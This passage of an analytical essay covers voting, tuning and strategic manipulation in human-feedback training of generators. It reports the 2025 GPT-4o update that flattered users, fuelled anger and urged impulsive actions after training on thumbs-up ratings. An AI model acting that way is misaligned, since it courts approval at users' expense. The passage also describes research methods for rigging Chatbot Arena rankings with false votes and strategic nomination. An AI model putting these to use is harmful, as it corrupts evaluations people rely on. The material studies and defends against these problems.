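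If large generators behave similarly, tuning one back may not restore what the first round disturbed elsewhere. Most of the targets came from changing a single weight in a Picbreeder network, which may have favoured that network. Its advantage held for two further targets made by an image-editing model, though other targets worked less well. The remedy also doesn't have to involve a crowd, because Lehman and Stanley reduced the damage by training new networks to imitate the internal organisation of Picbreeder's networks.

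### Votes that train a model

Combining votes with automatic search is older than RLHF for language models. Secretan and colleagues describe a 2006 system by Szumlanski and colleagues that combined people's votes into a measure of quality, then used an algorithm to breed characters for an interactive story that scored well on that measure. This spared voters much of the work, but Secretan and colleagues object that the system used everyone's input to reach a single objective. Critics of pooled reward models make a similar complaint.

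In the design that Klingemann and colleagues describe, Botto uses votes to retrain its prompt generator and filter, rather than to tune an image generator. What voters liked last week therefore affects pictures on new subjects, but the filter still applies one collective taste to everything.

A third hybrid changes the generator's weights in rounds. In each round, developers ask people to compare pictures from the current generator, then tune it gently. This can change the winner in the harbour example. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's generator, uses $\beta=1$ and fits many comparisons between randomly drawn pictures.

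| Rounds completed | Photograph | Watercolour | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| 6 | 54% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% | almost none |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | almost none |

Watercolour leads at first because everyone prefers it to neon. Tuning then makes neon so rare that raters hardly ever see it. The remaining comparisons favour photographs over watercolours by 55 to 45, so the ratio of photographs to watercolours grows by about 22% per round. The pooled fit is the same throughout, but repeating it leads to the style that wins the majority vote. The number of rounds is therefore in effect part of the voting rule, since a developer who stops after two rounds gets mostly watercolours and one who stops after 20 gets almost only photographs.

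*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) contrasts training on a whole population's past comparisons with adapting to feedback in real time. It takes the second approach and, because people's attention is limited, chooses the questions that reveal most about one user's wishes. A community could use the same idea by voting only on pairs of outputs where its answer is hard to predict, though it would still need a rule for combining the votes.

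Many companies already collect feedback from the people who use their products, but this gives users little control. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products and features that ask for feedback. Common problems included unclear wording and forms that were hard to find. The paper also cites a critical analysis of ChatGPT's feedback form, which concluded that the form encourages quick, simple ratings and discourages collective discussion.

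Such ratings can still change a model. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But a thumbs-up doesn't let users choose between the model before and after the change, a kind of choice Picbreeder's users could make at every step.

### Which tasks suit each method

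Pooled tuning works well for correcting faults that nearly everyone dislikes and that recur across many prompts, such as hands with extra fingers. Each judgement then also helps people who never took part. Tuning is probably better for long text too, because few people will read 15 versions of a report in each of 20 rounds of steering.

A repeated vote makes more sense for a single object that a group has to share, such as a mural of the harbour. The voters see the actual design before they approve it, and their preferences don't have to carry over to other prompts. Branching is better for exploring unfamiliar styles or serving conflicting tastes, if people have time to look around. It is a poor way to set a default for someone who wants one picture immediately.

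These recommendations rely partly on reasoning about how the methods work, because none of the experiments above tested each method with the same people and the same number of judgements. Hall and Yaman came closest by comparing live ratings with a learned score on one generator. But they didn't tune the generator, and both versions used the learned score to choose among random changes.

The finding that people preferred the crowd's pictures 60% of the time is also less certain than it looks. All 31 judges saw the same ten pairs, but the significance test treated their 310 answers as independent. The crowd's picture won in eight of the ten pairs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 11% of the time.

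### A direct test

A direct test could recruit 1,600 people from the population that a generator serves and divide them at random into 80 crowds of 20. Twenty crowds would use a repeated vote, 20 would use branching, 20 would use a single round of pooled tuning, and 20 would use several rounds of pooled tuning. One large crowd per procedure would not be enough, because an early choice could send it in an unusual direction.

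Every crowd would start with the same generator, prompts and pictures, and have the same total judging time. Both kinds of tuning should have the same total strength, and the vote should use the same counting rule as they do. If the counting rules differed, the experiment might measure the difference between a majority vote and a Borda count, the same confusion that comes from reading the harbour example carelessly.

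Other people from the same population would then judge the results without knowing which procedure produced them. They would see four pictures at a time, so that branching could show more than one line. About 780 independent judges, each making one comparison, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference for one procedure over another. Researchers should report both average satisfaction and satisfaction within the smaller taste groups.

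The judges should also see pictures for new prompts, to show how far each crowd's judgements carry over. For the vote and for branching, the untuned generator would have to make these pictures. Twenty people may provide too little data to tune a generator well, so researchers should repeat the test with larger crowds to find the size at which tuning starts to work better than steering.

Two of the comparisons would be especially informative. Comparing the two kinds of tuning, which both change the model's weights, would show what people gain by responding to new outputs. People can also respond in the repeated vote, so comparing it with tuning in rounds would show what changing the weights adds. At the end, each crowd would try to reverse one decision it regretted, and researchers would check what else had changed.

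## Can the feedback be manipulated or mislead?

People may misreport their preferences to get the result they want, or they may answer honestly and still reward something that is bad for them. A better voting rule can help only with the dishonest answers. Theorists have proved that raters can gain by lying, though most demonstrations are simulations, whereas OpenAI has reported a case in which honest ratings probably helped make a real chatbot overly flattering.

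### How the majority can lie its way to a photograph

In the harbour example, watercolour wins the Borda count when everyone votes honestly, because the 55% majority ranks it above neon. If the 55% falsely rank watercolour last, their preferred photograph wins. The 45% can then retaliate by falsely ranking neon first.

| Borda score | Everyone honest | Majority lies | Both groups lie |
|---|---|---|---|
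| Photograph | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Watercolour | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Neon | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

When both groups lie, neon wins, although every single user prefers watercolour to it.

The majority's lie moves watercolour below photograph only if more than 35% of all users join in, which is about 64% of the majority, so one dishonest rater among thousands doesn't change the ranking. Retaliation takes fewer people. Once the whole majority has lied, neon overtakes photograph if just over 10% of users falsely put it first.

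Majority voting gives neither group a reason to lie here, because Photograph beats both rivals head-to-head and the 45% already rank it last. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a rule that always picks one winner by majority vote will reward lying in some other population.

The strength of tuning changes the incentive to lie, because a generator produces a mixture of styles. After the majority's lie, the pooled fit puts the three styles only about 0.13 apart, so gentle tuning ($\beta=1$) gives 38% photographs, 33% neon pictures and 29% watercolours. If the majority values watercolour at 0.9, lying lowers its average value from 0.82 to 0.64, because a third of the pictures are neon. If it values watercolour at 0.1, lying raises the average only from 0.38 to 0.41 under gentle tuning, but from 0.10 to 0.76 under strong tuning ($\beta=10$). Strong tuning therefore rewards people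 who lie because they have strong preferences.

### Learning from the median rater

Theorists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that some existing methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, adapted here to pictures, one rater cares only about colour and another only about detail. Picture A scores 0.5 on both, while picture B scores 0.75 on colour and 0 on detail. The system adds up the two raters' values, so A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the colour lover pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes colour, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. Measured by their true preferences, she gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

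They also prove that under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can in the worst case destroy almost all the achievable welfare, no matter how many other raters there are. She does this by exaggerating her opinion of a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare when there are $k$ raters. The proof turns the learning method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed outputs. Both kinds of method can be terrible for everyone else.

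Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that makes lying nearly pointless. It estimates each rater's weights on the features separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the generator that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If each rater answers $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ features, the gain from lying is at most proportional to

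$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic terms. Here $\kappa$ is large when a rater's comparisons tell the system little about some of the outputs it might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The method gives up a good deal in return:

- It has to know which answers came from the same person, and it needs many answers from each. The bound on lost welfare includes a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term the same.
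- It assumes that the generator can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. The harbour violates this, since more photographs mean fewer watercolours.
- The welfare guarantee relies on the median being close to the average. When a population splits 55 to 45 on a feature, the median is simply the majority's weight, however strongly the minority feels.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes another approach, from auction design. During training, developers search for the lie that would benefit someone most and penalise the system according to how much the liar would gain. The review warns that this search can miss the best lie, so a system that seems safe in training may still fail against a more determined liar.

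### Picking one rater at random

Random dictatorship, the lottery that draws one user and produces her favourite, is fully strategyproof, and when everyone has the same preferences it produces their shared favourite. However, it ignores compromises, such as a watercolour that the majority likes almost as much as a photograph.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare the lottery can lose in the worst case, when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. The loss was limited in their four sets of real preferences because those preferences didn't have that structure. They also show that, under their assumptions, developers don't need a separate model for each person, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery or come arbitrarily close to it. Developers must fix each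 person's chance of being drawn before anyone answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when raters always choose what they value more. They assume that the finished system chooses between two given outputs at a time, with the same mix of pairs as in training. A rater who lies about watercolour and neon then only makes the system choose neon over watercolour more often, which the rater doesn't want. This result is consistent with the harbour example, where the same lie can help photograph because the generator ranks all three styles together.

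None of these guarantees covers false identities. Someone who opens ten accounts gets ten chances in the lottery, and enough fake accounts can move a median too.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

Users' votes determine how models rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena. A high rank brings companies publicity and customers. The models are anonymous during voting, but Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise them from their answers in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*.

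With over 190 models, any given one appears in about 1% of comparisons, so a cheat who votes only when her own model appears wastes most of her time. Earlier research estimated that rising a single place would take more than 10,000 votes. But a Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores jointly, so votes between two other models also affect hers. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues improved a model's rank with hundreds of votes by rigging every comparison. They used simulations to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard, and had told its operators about the threat in September 2024.

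In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use the link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count to explain such attacks. In their simplest attack, a voter chooses their own model when it appears and otherwise chooses the worse of the two models. The harbour majority does something similar when it pretends to prefer neon to watercolour. They tested this attack and two others on about 100,000 real votes covering 55 models.

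| Attack | What the cheat does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, simple rule | votes for her model or for the worse one | 15 places |
| False votes, recalculating the scores each time | casts whichever vote helps her model most | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | enters up to 10 copies of a model that hers beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| All kinds combined | – | 45 places |

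The largest gains took up to 10,000 false votes, a tenth of the dataset, but a rise of two or three places often took under 2,000. In the other attack, strategic prompting, the cheater asks questions only in a language in which her model excels and votes for the better answer every time. This is hard to police because each vote is honest and many ordinary users write in only one language.

*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) examines the security of image leaderboards and cites a finding that making 10% of votes hostile or careless can shift a model's rank by up to five places.

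These experiments show that rigging would work, but they don't show that anyone has done it. A sudden change at the top of the rankings isn't proof of cheating either. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, can change which models lead. It also lists defences that other researchers have proposed, including logins, limits on how fast people can vote, and software that detects suspicious votes. These defences make it harder to rig the rankings with false votes, but they don't address strategic prompting.

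### Publishing only the best of many tests

There is better evidence that companies privately test many versions of a model, a practice that doesn't require dishonest voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena before a release, and it identified 27 from Meta before Llama 4. The scores of versions that a company didn't release stayed unpublished.

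Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

Here $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$. To show this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

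LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped. It estimated the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this fades as new votes come in. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it also promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

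The overlap is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the bias comes from choosing whichever of two equally good versions got the luckier score. LMArena has the better case on the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20, and LMArena points out that they chose the spread of the simulated scores. A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect. If each score has a 95% margin of 20 points, about what the identical models had, the best of 27 equally good versions would score around 20 points too high on average. Further votes would shrink that excess.

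The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the operators didn't address companies picking the best score. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent this if the company uses the scores to choose which model to release. Many of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. The paper's proposal to publish every score, including those of private versions, would settle the matter whoever is right about the size of the effect.

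### When some votes count for more

Unequal votes make lying easier to organise. If voting weight depends on tokens, as it does in some of Botto's votes, a photograph lover with just over 35% of the weight could carry out the harbour majority's lie alone.

Counting every click equally has a similar effect, because it gives active people more weight. The fifty people who supplied most of the ratings in the Simulacra picture collection could have controlled its scores without spending anything. Capping each person's total weight would help, as long as people can't open extra accounts.

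Bridging, the method behind Community Notes, may be vulnerable to raters who pose as members of another camp. In the earlier example, a note scores 0.5 because a camp of 90% rates it 1 and a camp of 10% rates it 0. If a tenth of all raters moved from the large camp to the small one by imitating its ratings on other notes, then rated this note 1, the small camp's average would rise to 0.5 and the note's score to 0.75. This is conjecture about a simplified model, and X's additional checks may catch such raters.

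### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the chatbot much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

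OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.6 points. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer leads by 0.4. With $\beta=5$ and equal starting chances, the model gives the frank answer 88% of the time. If users' ratings count double, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and the frank one appears only 27% of the time, without any user changing their mind or lying.

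OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to elicit.

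Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, let behavioural problems block a release even if the model's metrics looked good, and give more weight to testers who talk to the model. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. In its first post on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

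In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also observed that a single default can't suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. That is true but has little to do with flattery. A personal profile learned from thumbs-up ratings could flatter each user in the way that works best on them. OpenAI saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the problem worse, but no evidence that it generally did.

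No voting rule would have fixed this either. If every user honestly prefers the flattering answer when rating it, the Borda count, majority voting and random dictatorship all select it. The failure occurs because the developer asks whether people like an answer now but wants to know whether it helps them.

### Evidence from controlled training

OpenAI observed the flattery directly, but the thumbs-up signal's role in it can only be inferred, because the company changed several things at once. Isolating the signal's effect would require two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained with it. Researchers could then ask each copy's users whether its advice was good, both right away and some weeks later.

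Singh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a related problem, learning to please a particular audience. They fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at a preference test without improving much at other things, but not that the model learned to flatter.

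### Whether principles and deliberation are safer

A written principle can define flattery as a fault even if people enjoy it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the update, but nobody had turned that part of the text into a release test. So people used the text to identify the behaviour as a fault only after users had encountered it.

People can also vote strategically when choosing the principles. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, 28% of one opinion group could block a statement by withholding their agreement, even if everyone in the other group agreed with it. People could reject statements they find acceptable in the hope of getting one they like better, though nothing in the project's results suggests that they did.

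Experiments with deliberating agents have shown some of this pressure. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, agents gained influence by writing more or cooperating less, but exaggerated numerical demands helped them less than accurate ones. The effects of length and cooperation held when the team repeated the experiment with five Gemini models. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly reports that in groups of people and AI agents, agents that readily adopted others' views lost influence over the group's final consensus.

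The procedure can also give some participants more influence by accident. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents playing different characters drafted constitutions in 40 sessions. One character, a digital rights expert, supplied 36% of the clauses whose source could be traced, while most of the others supplied around 15% each. The software ran the agents in alphabetical order of their file names, so this expert always proposed first. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, later speakers had more influence. The tasks differed, since one group built on a list of opening proposals while the other kept revising a draft, so the best position may depend on the task. Randomizing the order would at least prevent the same participant from having the advantage every time.

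Most of this evidence comes from simulated people, who had no stake in the result. The constitution experiment included a character meant to be an adversary, but it mostly agreed with everyone else. Such tests can reveal weaknesses in a procedure, but real people would probably work harder to exploit those weaknesses.
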